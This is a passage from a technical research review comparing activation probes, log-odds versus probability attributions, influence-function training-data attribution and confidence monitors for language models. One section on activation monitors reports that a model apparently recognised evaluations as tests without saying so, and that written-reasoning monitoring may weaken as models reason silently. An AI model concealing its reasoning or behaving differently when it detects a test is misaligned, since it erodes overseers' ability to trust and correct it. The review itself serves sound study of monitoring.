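| Second set, right and wrong answers to the same question | 0.74 | Classifier based on word frequencies | 0.75 |

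The six facts include the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. Together with the log-probabilities, they matched the probe on the second set. Adding the probe raised the AUROC from 0.681 to 0.734, but the 95% confidence interval for this gain ran from −0.006 to 0.109.

Difficulty can't explain the last row, because both responses in each pair answer the same question. The probe detects something about the model's reasoning there, but so does a classifier that only counts words in the same text. Kirin found that in 78% of such pairs the wrong answer came earlier in the text than the right one, and that the probe did well mainly on those pairs. Both methods may be detecting hasty reasoning. On school mathematics problems, the probe scored the right answer higher in only 53% of pairs, which is consistent with chance.

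Controls of this kind don't always eliminate the probe's advantage. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) used a model's activations, taken before it had written anything, to predict whether it would answer factual questions correctly, and compared this probe with classifiers that used only the question. On a new benchmark, activations from Qwen3-1.7B added at most about 3 percentage points of accuracy. On two established sets of trivia questions, activations from Llama 3.2 3B added 21 to 25 points. The Llama probe also kept most of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when Kazei applied it to a different set of questions. One possible reason is that Llama's training included a stage that taught it to refuse questions it tended to answer wrongly. The value of a probe may therefore depend on how developers trained the model.

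### Errors that probes miss

A good average score can hide a high failure rate on particular kinds of error. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained a probe to predict whether long mathematical solutions by Qwen3 would end in the right answer. To find out where each wrong solution had failed, they restarted the model from many points in it and counted how often it then reached the right answer. They divided the wrong solutions into three kinds:

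- A capability gap is a problem that the model almost never solves, even from the start.
- A solution ruined by a single step could still have succeeded before that step but almost never could after it.
- A near miss could still have succeeded from every point they tested.

The probe failed to catch an error if it gave the wrong solution at least a 50% chance of being right. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it failed to catch 47% of near misses and 81% of solutions ruined by a single step. The rate for capability gaps was within two percentage points of 81%. The probe was still well calibrated overall because most of the solutions were right, and they dominate the average.

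The probe's AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.77 for a classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked. This lead was real but smaller than the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance as the minimum for concluding that a probe uses information from the activations. A rule that used only the solution's length was at least as good as any single probe at locating the step that ruined the solution.

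The high miss rate for ruined solutions may come from how the probe was trained rather than from the activations. A second probe read the same activations but was trained partly on the restarts. It scored ruined solutions lower than near misses, while the original probe had scored them higher. The two probes also differed in other ways, so the study doesn't show that the labels caused the reversal.

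A probe may also track something that usually goes with being right. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe on first answers to trivia questions, then asked the models the same questions again without changing the probe. With Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose for almost every wrong answer the model repeated, even though the answer was still wrong. The score seemed to follow the model's tendency to keep an answer. The pattern appeared partly in Llama-3-8B but did not hold for four other models on questions left out of training.

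### Activation monitors in use

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already runs some production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its interpretability team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, but wants to improve them because monitoring a model's written reasoning may become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

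*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one tool of this kind, the natural language autoencoder. The autoencoder consists of two copies of a language model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other estimates the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate estimates, so nobody has to label answers as right or wrong. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool's descriptions suggested that the model had recognized some situations as tests without saying so.

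Such monitors look for signs of misconduct or hidden reasoning, and the probability of an answer isn't a serious alternative for that purpose. The comparisons between probes and output confidence are therefore weak evidence about whether Anthropic's monitors work, and there is little other evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

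### A comparison that would settle the matter

For wrong answers, researchers could settle the matter by training two monitors on the same labelled examples. One would use everything available except activations, including the answer's log-probability and margin, the model's stated confidence, the agreement between repeated samples, and a language model trained to judge the text. The other would also use the activations. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) makes part of this comparison, testing a probe against a baseline that combines log-probabilities, stated confidence and whether the model's first answer was right, and against a classifier that uses word frequencies and text length.

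The test should count only answers the model gave with high confidence and measure how many errors each monitor catches when people can review, say, 5% of those answers. It should include pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, to rule out question difficulty as an explanation, and datasets that neither monitor saw in training. The models should be recent ones that can reason before they answer, since Gorbett and colleagues turned reasoning off in their study. If the second monitor caught clearly more errors under these conditions, that would justify the effort of getting access to activations. If it caught more only on familiar datasets, a probe would be worth using only where someone can keep supplying labelled answers from the task at hand.

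## Whether log-odds attributions find the real causes of a confident decision

An attribution method can use log-odds to undo compression and also compare cases with several cues missing to reveal redundant evidence. Delaunay tested whether this combination works better on models that return probabilities over fixed answers without writing text. The tests compared Shapley values for the probability with Shapley values for the log-odds, first on ordinary text and then on notes with a planted cause. Log-odds gave no consistent gain on ordinary text. On the planted notes, they were better at finding cues that could replace each other and worse at finding cues that only worked together.

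### KernelSHAP on two scales

A whole note has too many subsets of words for anyone to calculate exact Shapley values. KernelSHAP is a standard way to estimate them:

1. Make up to 512 shortened versions of the note by deleting different sets of words.
2. Run the model on each version and record the probability of the answer it gave to the full note.
3. Fit a formula that predicts this probability by adding up one number for each word present.
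4. Use those numbers as the words' scores.

The fit gives some versions more weight than others. For a version that keeps $k$ of the note's $M$ words, the weight is

$$\pi = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

With these weights, the scores equal the Shapley values if the fit includes every subset of the words. For notes of up to nine words, 512 versions are enough to cover every subset. The weights are largest for versions with very few words missing or very few left. In a 20-word note, a version that keeps one word has nearly 49,000 times the weight of a version that keeps ten.

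The log-odds version of KernelSHAP changes only the third step, where it predicts the log-odds instead of the probability. A probability of exactly 0 or 1 would have infinite log-odds, so Delaunay first clips the probabilities, raising any below 0.0001 to that value and lowering any above 0.9999:

$$v = \log\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p}, \qquad \tilde p = \min(\max(p,\,0.0001),\,0.9999)$$

This keeps the log-odds between −9.21 and 9.21. The SHAP software already offers log-odds as an option, and the log-odds version can reuse the same runs of the model.

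A sum of word scores described these models poorly on either scale. On yes-or-no questions about pairs of sentences, the fitted sums accounted for a median of 3% of the weighted variation in probability and 33% of the variation in log-odds. These figures describe different quantities, so the higher one doesn't show that log-odds is the better scale. Much of a word's effect must therefore depend on which other words are present.

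### The stroke note again

In the note about the man with signs of a stroke, leave-one-out ranked filler such as "glasses" among the top five words. Delaunay also applied three methods that delete several words at a time. One of them, LIME, fits a similar sum but gives most weight to versions close to the full note.

| Method | Five highest-scoring words, in order |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | minutes, droop, glasses, arrived, insistence |
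| LIME | droop, slurred, sudden, speech, ambulance |
| KernelSHAP, probability | slurred, ambulance, sudden, emergency, droop |
| KernelSHAP, log-odds | droop, slurred, sudden, ambulance, emergency |

All three methods drop "minutes" and "glasses" because they also measure the effect of "droop" in versions where "slurred" is missing. The choice of scale matters much less. Both kinds of KernelSHAP pick the same five words, and switching to log-odds mainly moves "droop" from fifth place to first. LIME ranks the three stroke words first using the probability.

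A doctor would probably prefer the log-odds order, but that doesn't make it more accurate. The model may have relied on "ambulance" more than on "droop", and nobody knows the true order for this note.

### No consistent gain on ordinary text

Delaunay compared the methods on 40 triage notes and 60 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, a public dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The main measure was comprehensiveness, the average drop in the output after deleting the highest-scoring words, from 1% to 50% of the text.

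KernelSHAP clearly beat leave-one-out whether it explained probabilities or log-odds, but neither version consistently beat the other. Each version led for all six decision models when Delaunay measured the drop on that version's own scale. The probability version led by 0.001 to 0.014 and the log-odds version by about 1%, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

Each version thus came out ahead in its own units. The results for one small model, Tev1-0.8B, show how this can happen.

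| Task | Drop in probability: probability version | Drop in probability: log-odds version | Drop in log-odds: probability version | Drop in log-odds: log-odds version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, three options | 0.658 | 0.664 | 4.71 | 4.93 |
| Sentence pairs, yes or no | 0.563 | 0.497 | 4.99 | 4.81 |
| Triage, three options | 0.453 | 0.446 | 2.87 | 2.81 |
| Triage, yes or no | 0.422 | 0.445 | 2.46 | 2.68 |
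| Average over all texts | 0.541 | 0.527 | 3.98 | 4.02 |

On each task, the same version leads on both measures. The measures give different leaders only when averaged across tasks, because the unit determines how much each task counts. On sentence pairs with three options, the log-odds version leads by 0.006 in probability but by 0.22 in log-odds, which outweighs its deficit of 0.19 on the yes-or-no version of the task.

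Delaunay traces that deficit to shortened versions whose probability was close to 0. Their log-odds were far below those of the other versions, so they influenced the fit disproportionately.

### Measures that favour their own scale

Comprehensiveness is computed only from the model's outputs, so a method can optimize for it directly. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) asks why anyone should use another method if the attribution that maximizes the measure can be computed. It also proves that leave-one-out is, by definition, the best possible method on two other measures. Judging a log-odds method by its score on a log-odds measure is circular in the same way, though less so.

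The scores also depend on the model's confidence. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a way to raise the scores by manipulating that confidence without changing the predictions or the explanations. If one model scores higher than another, that may therefore be only weak evidence that its explanations are better.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that comprehensiveness and two other common measures can rank two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the choice of measure should depend on the explanation's purpose. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, go further and argue that asking which attribution is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method's assumptions define what it measures. The scale is one of those assumptions.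 *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) reports that a feature's Shapley value can change sign depending on whether it is computed for the probability, the log-odds or the final decision.

The question becomes well-posed if the test doesn't depend on the scale used to measure effects, such as checking whether removing a feature changes the model's choice. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, gave language models pairs of options, such as two drugs, described by four attributes. They fitted the choices with a formula that adds up the attributes' effects in log-odds, then checked whether the attribute with the largest effect was the one the model named as most important.

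In the three settings where Freedman and Toni tested removals, the attribute picked out by the formula differed from the one the model had named in 314 cases. Removing the formula's attribute changed the choice in 59% of these cases, compared with 36% for the one the model had named. Contributions in log-odds can therefore identify real causes. But Freedman and Toni didn't compare them with contributions to the probability, and many of the choices may not have been confident, because every pair of options involved a trade-off.

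Agreement with human judgement doesn't depend on the scale either, but it can favour a less faithful method. On triage notes, about 55% of the words that leave-one-out ranked highest for Tev1-0.8B came from the sentences with the clinical signs, compared with 48% or 49% for both kinds of KernelSHAP. But when Delaunay deleted each method's highest-ranked words, leave-one-out was the least faithful of these methods.

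### Planted rules

Researchers can avoid these problems by planting the cause themselves. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) added marker words to a classifier's training data and checked that the classifier had learned to rely on them. Delaunay put the rule in the question instead. One note about a minor sunburn contains the phrase "without tagged saffron blistering", and the question tells the model to answer "immediate" if the note mentions the code word "saffron". Without a code word, the probability of "immediate" for such notes was below 0.02.

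OR rules applied if the note contained any of two or three code words, and AND rules applied only if it contained both of two code words. The true cause is known only when the model follows the rule, so Delaunay explained only answers that followed it. Decision models with at least 3 billion parameters followed the rule in 85% to 96% of cases, and the two smaller models followed it much less often.

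The table shows each method's precision, the share of its top-ranked words that were code words. For a rule with two code words, for example, precision is the share of the top two words that were code words.

| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP, probability | KernelSHAP, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Either of two | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
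| Any of three | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Both of two | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| One code word and a lookalike | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Leave-one-out fails on the OR rules because deleting one code word leaves another that still triggers the rule. Using log-odds would not change leave-one-out's ranking. LIME probably fails because it gives the most weight to versions close to the full note, which usually still contain a code word. KernelSHAP gives much more weight to nearly empty versions, where a single code word can change the answer.

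KernelSHAP succeeds on either scale, so measuring a word's effect while other words are missing solves the problem, and the choice of scale adds almost nothing. The largest gap between the two scales is on notes with a lookalike, such as "satin" beside the code word "velvet", and it is not statistically significant.

### Cues that replace each other and cues that need each other

A list of word scores can't distinguish an OR rule from an AND rule, because both give the two code words equal credit. To tell them apart, Delaunay measured interactions between pairs of words. Let $v$ be the output, in probability or log-odds, and let $\varnothing$ stand for a version with neither word. The interaction of words $a$ and $b$ is

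$$I = v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\varnothing)$$

The interaction $I$ between two words is the effect of adding both minus the effects of adding each one alone. It is negative if the words can replace each other and positive if the effect requires both. The Shapley interaction index averages $I$ over versions of the note with different other words present. Delaunay computed it for the five highest-scoring words in each note, which takes 32 runs per note. A method recovers the rule if it identifies the right pair, or all the right pairs for three code words, with the correct sign.

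| Rule | Recovered, probability | Recovered, log-odds | Explanations tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 0.877 | 0.975 | 81 |
| Any of three | 0.825 | 0.963 | 80 |
| Both of two | 1.000 | 0.911 | 79 |

The two versions of the triage note with low blood pressure show why log-odds do better on OR rules.

| Note | Interaction in probability | Interaction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate findings | −0.146 | 0 |
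| The same finding twice | −0.239 | −3.4 |

In probability, the separate findings also look redundant, and a background word that only supports the answer can look redundant with a code word. Log-odds remove this false overlap, which makes the true pair easier to identify. For rules with two code words, both scales gave the correct sign in 99% of cases, so the whole improvement from log-odds came from finding the right pair.

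With an AND rule, the difficulty arises near 0, where log-odds magnify small fluctuations in the same way as they magnify evidence near 1. Suppose the probability is 0.99 for the version with both code words and 0.01 for the other three. The code words then have an interaction of 0.98 in probability and 9.2 in log-odds. Suppose also that, in versions missing at least one code word, the probability is 0.001 with neither or both of two background words and 0.01 with just one. The background words' interaction is only −0.018 in probability but −4.6 in log-odds, half the size of the code words' interaction.

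Clipping can also create false interactions. Suppose the log-odds are −12 with neither word, −10 with either one alone and −8 with both. The effects add, so the interaction is zero. Clipping raises every value except the −8 to −9.21, which produces an interaction of +1.21. Delaunay blames clipping for the weaker result on AND rules and suggests a smoother lower limit, but hasn't tested one.

Log-odds did not improve attributions on OR rules for Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary language model with the same underlying network as the decision model Tev1-4B but without the extra training for decisions. Delaunay had it answer with a single letter, and its answers on these rules were about as saturated as those of the decision models. Delaunay infers that the benefit of log-odds depends on something specific to decision models as well as on saturation.

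Another possible explanation is that the two models differed in how much compression there was to undo. Delaunay measured saturation by how often the probability exceeded 0.95, which doesn't show how far above 0.95 it was. Probabilities of 0.96 and 0.999 both count as saturated, but their log-odds are 3.2 and 6.9.

### Choosing a scale with four runs

An investigator usually doesn't know in advance whether two cues can replace each other or only work together, and so can't tell which scale to use. Delaunay calculates $I$ once, from four versions of the note that contain only $a$, only $b$, both or neither, with all other words deleted. If $I$ is negative, the investigator examines the pair in log-odds, and if it is positive, in probability. On the planted rules, the sign of $I$ was correct in every case when calculated in probability and in at least 98% of cases when calculated in log-odds.

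Those rates are probably higher than an investigator should expect on real text. Delaunay applied the test to the true code words, but an investigator would first have to find the candidates. The benchmark also contained no pairs of independent cues. In probability, the two separate triage findings have an interaction of −0.146, so the test would wrongly classify them as redundant. In log-odds their interaction is zero, so log-odds are safer for this first step when cues may be independent.

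A negative interaction is ambiguous even in log-odds. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that it can mean either that two features substitute for each other or that one switches the other off. Suppose a low blood pressure reading raises the log-odds from 1.1 to 4.5, and a remark that the cuff was faulty brings them back to 1.1 but has no effect alone. The interaction is −3.4, the same as for the note that reports one finding twice. The individual outputs distinguish the two cases, because the remark alone leaves the log-odds at 1.1 while either duplicate line alone raises them to 4.5. An investigator should look at all four outputs as well as the sign.

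Knowing the signs of the interactions seems to matter more than choosing the scale. Delaunay asked four models to predict Tev1-0.8B's answers to 55 notes from an explanation, without showing them the rule. With word scores alone, Gemma4-31B predicted 80% correctly. Adding the signs of the interactions raised this to 98% on either scale. Nimble-9B's accuracy rose from 80% to 91% with signs from the probability version and to 96% with signs from the log-odds version. The other two models' accuracy changed by at most two percentage points.

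### From planted rules to real evidence

The results on interactions come from few notes. The 81 explanations for rules with either of two code words cover only 14 notes, and the 80 for rules with any of three cover only nine, because Delaunay tested the same notes on several models and with two types of question. The code words also differ from ordinary evidence. The question states what "saffron" means, whereas a model learns from training that clammy skin is a bad sign, and clammy skin partly overlaps with other signs.

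Deleting words creates another problem, because the model has to judge broken sentences and, at the extreme, an empty note. The choice of reference may matter more than the choice of scale. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated loan applications with known default risks. They explained each rejection by comparing the applicant with a group that had narrowly passed. Choosing a more similar group changed the leading reason for 32% of rejected applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula changed the leading reason for only about 7%.

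Filling the gaps with realistic text would avoid broken sentences, but an investigator would then have to average over many possible replacements. Sudjianto and Burakov show that the result also depends on the scale used for averaging. If the log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4, their average is 2, but averaging the probabilities and converting back to log-odds gives 1.05.

A stronger test would plant cues in a model's training data, as *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* did, but use plausible clinical phrases instead of code words. Some pairs of cues would act independently, some would be interchangeable, and some would work only together. Researchers would confirm on separate notes that the model had learned each relationship. They could then compare how often attributions on each scale identified the right pair and relationship across hundreds of different notes. To find out whether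 decision models are a special case, they should match answers from different kinds of model by log-odds instead of by whether the probability exceeds 0.95.

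## Whether log-odds gradients trace confident predictions to training data

Training-data attribution identifies which training documents influenced a model's output, for example to find where it picked up a false claim. The direct method, leave-one-out, is to delete a document, retrain the model and see how its answer changes. Doing this for every document behind a large language model takes too much compute, so researchers estimate the result from gradients. The usual gradients contain a factor of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct word, so they nearly vanish for the words it has learned best. Log-odds gradients don't have this factor. Switching to them greatly improved tracing in small fine-tuned models, but a similar change did badly on a large pretrained model.

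### How influence functions score a document

A model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts the text. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would rise as each of the model's weights increases. An influence function combines the gradient for a training document $d$ with the gradient for a query $q$, which is a prompt together with the answer to explain:

$$\tau(d,q) = \nabla_\theta L(q)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(d)$$

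Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the training loss curves. The formula follows from two steps:

1. Giving $d$ slightly more importance in training moves the weights in the direction $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(d)$. They move less where the loss curves steeply, because the rest of the training data holds them in place there.
2. Multiplying this movement by the query's gradient gives the change in the query's loss.

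The score $\tau$ is therefore the predicted fall in the query's loss per unit of extra importance given to the document. It is large when learning the document and learning the answer require similar changes to the weights.

The Hessian of a large model is too big to compute, so methods differ mainly in how they approximate it. Grad-Dot leaves it out, EK-FAC approximates it layer by layer, and TRAK and TrackStar estimate it from compressed gradients. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that the formula also assumes training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks.

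### Why well-learned tokens almost vanish

A language model's loss on a document is usually the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$ over its tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The alternative is the negative log-odds, $-\log(p/(1-p))$. The gradients of the two losses for one token are

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{\nabla p}{p}, \qquad \nabla L_{\text{NLO}} = -\frac{\nabla p}{p} - \frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = -\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}$$

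and therefore

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{NLO}}$$

The two gradients point in the same direction, but the factor $1-p$ shrinks the cross-entropy gradient toward zero as $p$ approaches 1.

| Probability of the token | Factor $1-p$ | Size relative to a token at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1/50 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 1/5,000 |

Suppose a training document states that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, and the model now predicts "Warsaw" there with probability 0.9999. If it gives a filler word in the same document a probability of 0.5, and the two words' log-odds gradients are equally long, the filler word contributes 5,000 times as much as "Warsaw" to the cross-entropy gradient. The document may then rank low for a question about Curie's birthplace, although it states the answer.

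The query's own answer has the same factor, but if the answer is a single token, the factor multiplies every document's score by the same number and doesn't change the ranking. The distortion in the ranking comes from the model's confidence on the training tokens.

Once the model predicts "Warsaw" with near certainty, the token's loss gradient is small, which is accurate in the sense that a little more training on that token would barely change the weights. But the gradient at the end of training doesn't reflect how much the token changed the weights earlier, while the model was learning the fact. An exact Hessian could partly compensate, because the loss also curves less where the model is confident, but practical approximations may not capture this lower curvature. Log-odds gradients restore the token's influence on the score, but the score then no longer estimates the effect of leaving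 a document out of ordinary training.

### TRAK's use of log-odds

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) first used log-odds in this kind of attribution, but for a different reason. It approximates a neural network by logistic regression, a simple model for which statisticians already had a good leave-one-out formula. The approximation requires an output that is roughly linear in the weights, so *TRAK* uses the log-odds $f$ of the correct answer. Since $-\log p = \log(1+e^{-f})$, training the network then looks like fitting a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients of $f$.

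The leave-one-out formula multiplies each training example's log-odds gradient by $1-p$, so TRAK does too. This turns it back into the cross-entropy gradient. Park and colleagues tested TRAK on image and text classifiers by predicting how models would behave after retraining on random halves of their data. It did about as well as a method that needed over 100 times as much computation, so TRAK can predict retraining well with this factor included.

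For a language model, TRAK applies one factor to the whole document, equal to 1 minus the average probability of its tokens, so it restores the cross-entropy weighting only roughly. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) drops this factor and also uses log-odds gradients for each training token in other attribution methods.

### Tracing fictitious facts

Yu and colleagues invented facts so that they would know which documents taught each one. For their Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), they fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-4B on two kinds of documents. Some describe made-up functions that always return the same made-up token. Others give arbitrary routing rules, such as sending a suitcase to the Birch queue if it has a red strap and to the Cedar queue otherwise. The queries use different wording from the documents, such as "valise" instead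 of "suitcase". If $N$ documents teach a fact, recall is the share of them that a method ranks in its top $N$.

Most experiments used 50 facts with up to 50 documents each. Existing methods did worse with more documents per fact. On the function task, TRAK's recall fell from 0.88 with one document per fact to 0.07 with fifty, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Recall fell further with distractors, which are one-line documents that copy the query's form and end in the right token but describe a different function. TRAK's recall dropped to about zero and EK-FAC's averaged 0.06. On routing rules, no gradient method exceeded 0.32.

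The decline with more documents may have causes other than the gradients. The researchers kept the number of training steps roughly constant, so the model saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact but only four times when there were fifty. A true leave-one-out score would also be small when fifty documents teach the same fact, just as deleting one of two lines about low blood pressure changes nothing, even though the benchmark requires a method to find all fifty.

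Yu and colleagues replaced cross-entropy gradients with log-odds gradients and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. The table shows Grad-Dot's recall for one model trained with distractors and fifty documents per fact.

| Gradient | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Averages over different numbers of documents per fact show that the two changes matter in different settings.

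| Task and method | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top ten | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, Grad-Dot | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions, EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With distractors, Grad-Dot | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| With distractors, EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Routing rules, Grad-Dot | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
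| Routing rules, EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Without distractors, log-odds gradients solve the function task almost by themselves. With distractors, they do little until the researchers also select tokens. The researchers attribute this to dilution, in which irrelevant tokens drown out the few that matter, but much of the problem comes from document length. Token scores are averaged, so a fact document's total is divided by about 240 and a distractor's by only about 12. With log-odds gradients, summing the scores instead gives recall of 0.85 for Grad-Dot and 0.99 for EK-FAC, without any token selection. With cross-entropy gradients, summing gives only 0.06 and 0.44, so the change of loss still matters.

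The token scores support the explanation based on $1-p$. For one document about a routing rule, cross-entropy gave the highest scores to the item names, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. Log-odds gave the highest scores to the words for the outcome, which moved the document up to 12th. TRAK's factor also explains why it ranked a distractor first for every query. The model had memorized the fact documents, so their factors were below 0.01, while the distractors' factors were 0.17 to 0.20.

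Across six methods that normally use cross-entropy, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 (TrackStar) to 72 (Grad-Dot) percentage points. The exception was TrackStar on distractors, where recall reached only 0.13, possibly because its gradient normalization favours short documents.

BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model, scored 1.00 on both tasks without distractors and 0.96 with them. It does well because the query and the right documents share rare words, such as the name of the function. Log-odds gradients thus mostly recovered links that BM25 could already find with much less compute, and they scored far below BM25 on routing rules.

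### Removing the documents and retraining

A test on real facts avoids some of these problems. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, on about 1.56 million examples from Wikipedia sentences in the FTRACE-TREX dataset. For 50 facts that the model had learned, they used each method to choose 11,522 examples to remove. They retrained the model eight times for each gradient method and measured how many percentage points accuracy on those facts fell.

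| Method | Usual score | Log-odds | Log-odds, top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | – |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 |
| Grad-Dot | 7 | 22 | 23 |

TRAK improved by a factor of 4.9 before rounding. This improvement is the best evidence for log-odds gradients because the test measures what a model fails to learn without the chosen examples. Selecting the top ten tokens made little difference in this test.

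Some of the gain came from removing more general material. Removing the examples TRAK selected using log-odds also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kind by 12 points, compared with 4 points when it used its usual score. Some of the removed examples probably helped the model learn what sort of answer a question needs, such as a city for a birthplace.

Removing the examples that annotators had marked as stating the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points, while removing BM25's choices lowered it by 15. Keyword search is therefore better at finding documents that state a fact, but influence methods can be better at finding documents the model depends on. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) also found that BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding sentences that stated a fact, but that one further training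 step on a sentence chosen by TrackStar raised the probability of the right answer about twice as much as a step on one chosen by BM25. No method was best on every task in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark by Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) that covers data selection, toxicity filtering and facts.

### Evidence from a pretrained model

Chang and colleagues tested attribution on an 8-billion-parameter model pretrained on a 160-billion-token corpus. They measured mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the highest-ranked sentence that states the fact being traced. Log-odds gradients with TRAK's single factor per document scored 0.001. Applying the factor to each token instead, which restores the cross-entropy gradient, raised the score to 0.122.

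The per-document factor had little effect, so the 0.001 is close to what log-odds gradients would score without it. This is the opposite of the result on CATT. However, this version of TRAK neither selected tokens nor scaled the gradients to equal length, and either step might have helped. In another comparison, log-odds scored 0.293 and cross-entropy 0.295. This doesn't show which is better, because the researchers applied the factor to each token, which makes the two gradients the same.

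The two models also differed greatly in how well they had learned their documents. The factors in the pretrained model ranged from 0.6 to 1, so the average token probability in a sentence was at most 0.4, compared with above 0.99 for the fact documents in CATT's distractor experiment. Pretraining usually shows a model each document only a few times, so there may be much less saturation for log-odds to correct. Log-odds gradients also give more weight to every other predictable token, such as the end of a common phrase, and in a large corpus these tokens may outweigh the useful ones.

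Some saturation probably does occur in pretraining. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar retrieved fewer passages stating a fact when that fact appeared more than 10,000 times in the corpus. They suggest the model may have learned such facts early, leaving only small gradients at the end of training.

### A test at pretraining scale

Sindlinger and colleagues provide a design for a more decisive test. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models without the sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and without many of the sentences that mention only one part. This identified facts that a model had learned from the removed sentences, including 261 facts for a model trained on Wikipedia. For these facts, at most 26% of the ten sentences that influence functions ranked highest mentioned both parts. All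 the methods used cross-entropy gradients.

Researchers could repeat this with both losses, keeping the Hessian estimate and gradient scaling the same. They should compare averaging the token scores, summing them and selecting only the top ones, to separate the effect of the loss from that of document length. For each version, they would remove the highest-ranked documents, retrain several models from scratch and measure accuracy on the chosen facts and on related ones. For comparison, they would also remove equal numbers of documents chosen by keyword search and at random. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) proposes a more practical standard, which is how much attribution improves pretraining decisions with the same resources.

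The same experiment could test whether the factor $1-p$ hides the evidence, if researchers group the facts by the probability the model gives to the training tokens that state them. If the factor does hide it, log-odds gradients should help most where this probability is near 1 and make little difference where it is low.

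## Whether margins make better confidence monitors than the top probability

Many monitors have access only to a model's outputs, so their designers must choose among scores such as the top probability, the log-odds and the margin. On yes-or-no questions, these three scores rank cases identically, so the choice can't improve the ranking. With three or more possible answers, the rankings can differ. Recent studies show that the margin beats a model's stated confidence and some raw scores, but there is little evidence that it beats the top probability.

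### The same order on yes-or-no questions

On a yes-or-no question, a monitor that sends the least confident 5% of answers to a person will send the same answers whether it measures confidence by top probability, entropy or margin. *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (Cenacchi, Cao and Yang, 2026) reports identical AUROCs for the three scores on six real datasets with two classes. On the one dataset with more classes, the AUROCs were 0.503 for top probability, 0.505 for entropy and 0.502 for margin.

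Log-odds can still help with rounding. A probability stored with limited precision can round to exactly 1, which leaves the most confident cases tied. This happens at log-odds of about 8 with 16-bit numbers and about 17 with 32-bit numbers. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) lists such ties among the reasons the top probability can fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that ties matter even at the usual 32-bit precision, where rounding lowered the AUROC of one image classifier by 9% on the CIFAR-10 photographs. It proposes using 64-bit logits or shrinking the logits before the softmax. Log-odds also avoid the problem if they are computed from the logits rather than from a probability that has already been rounded.

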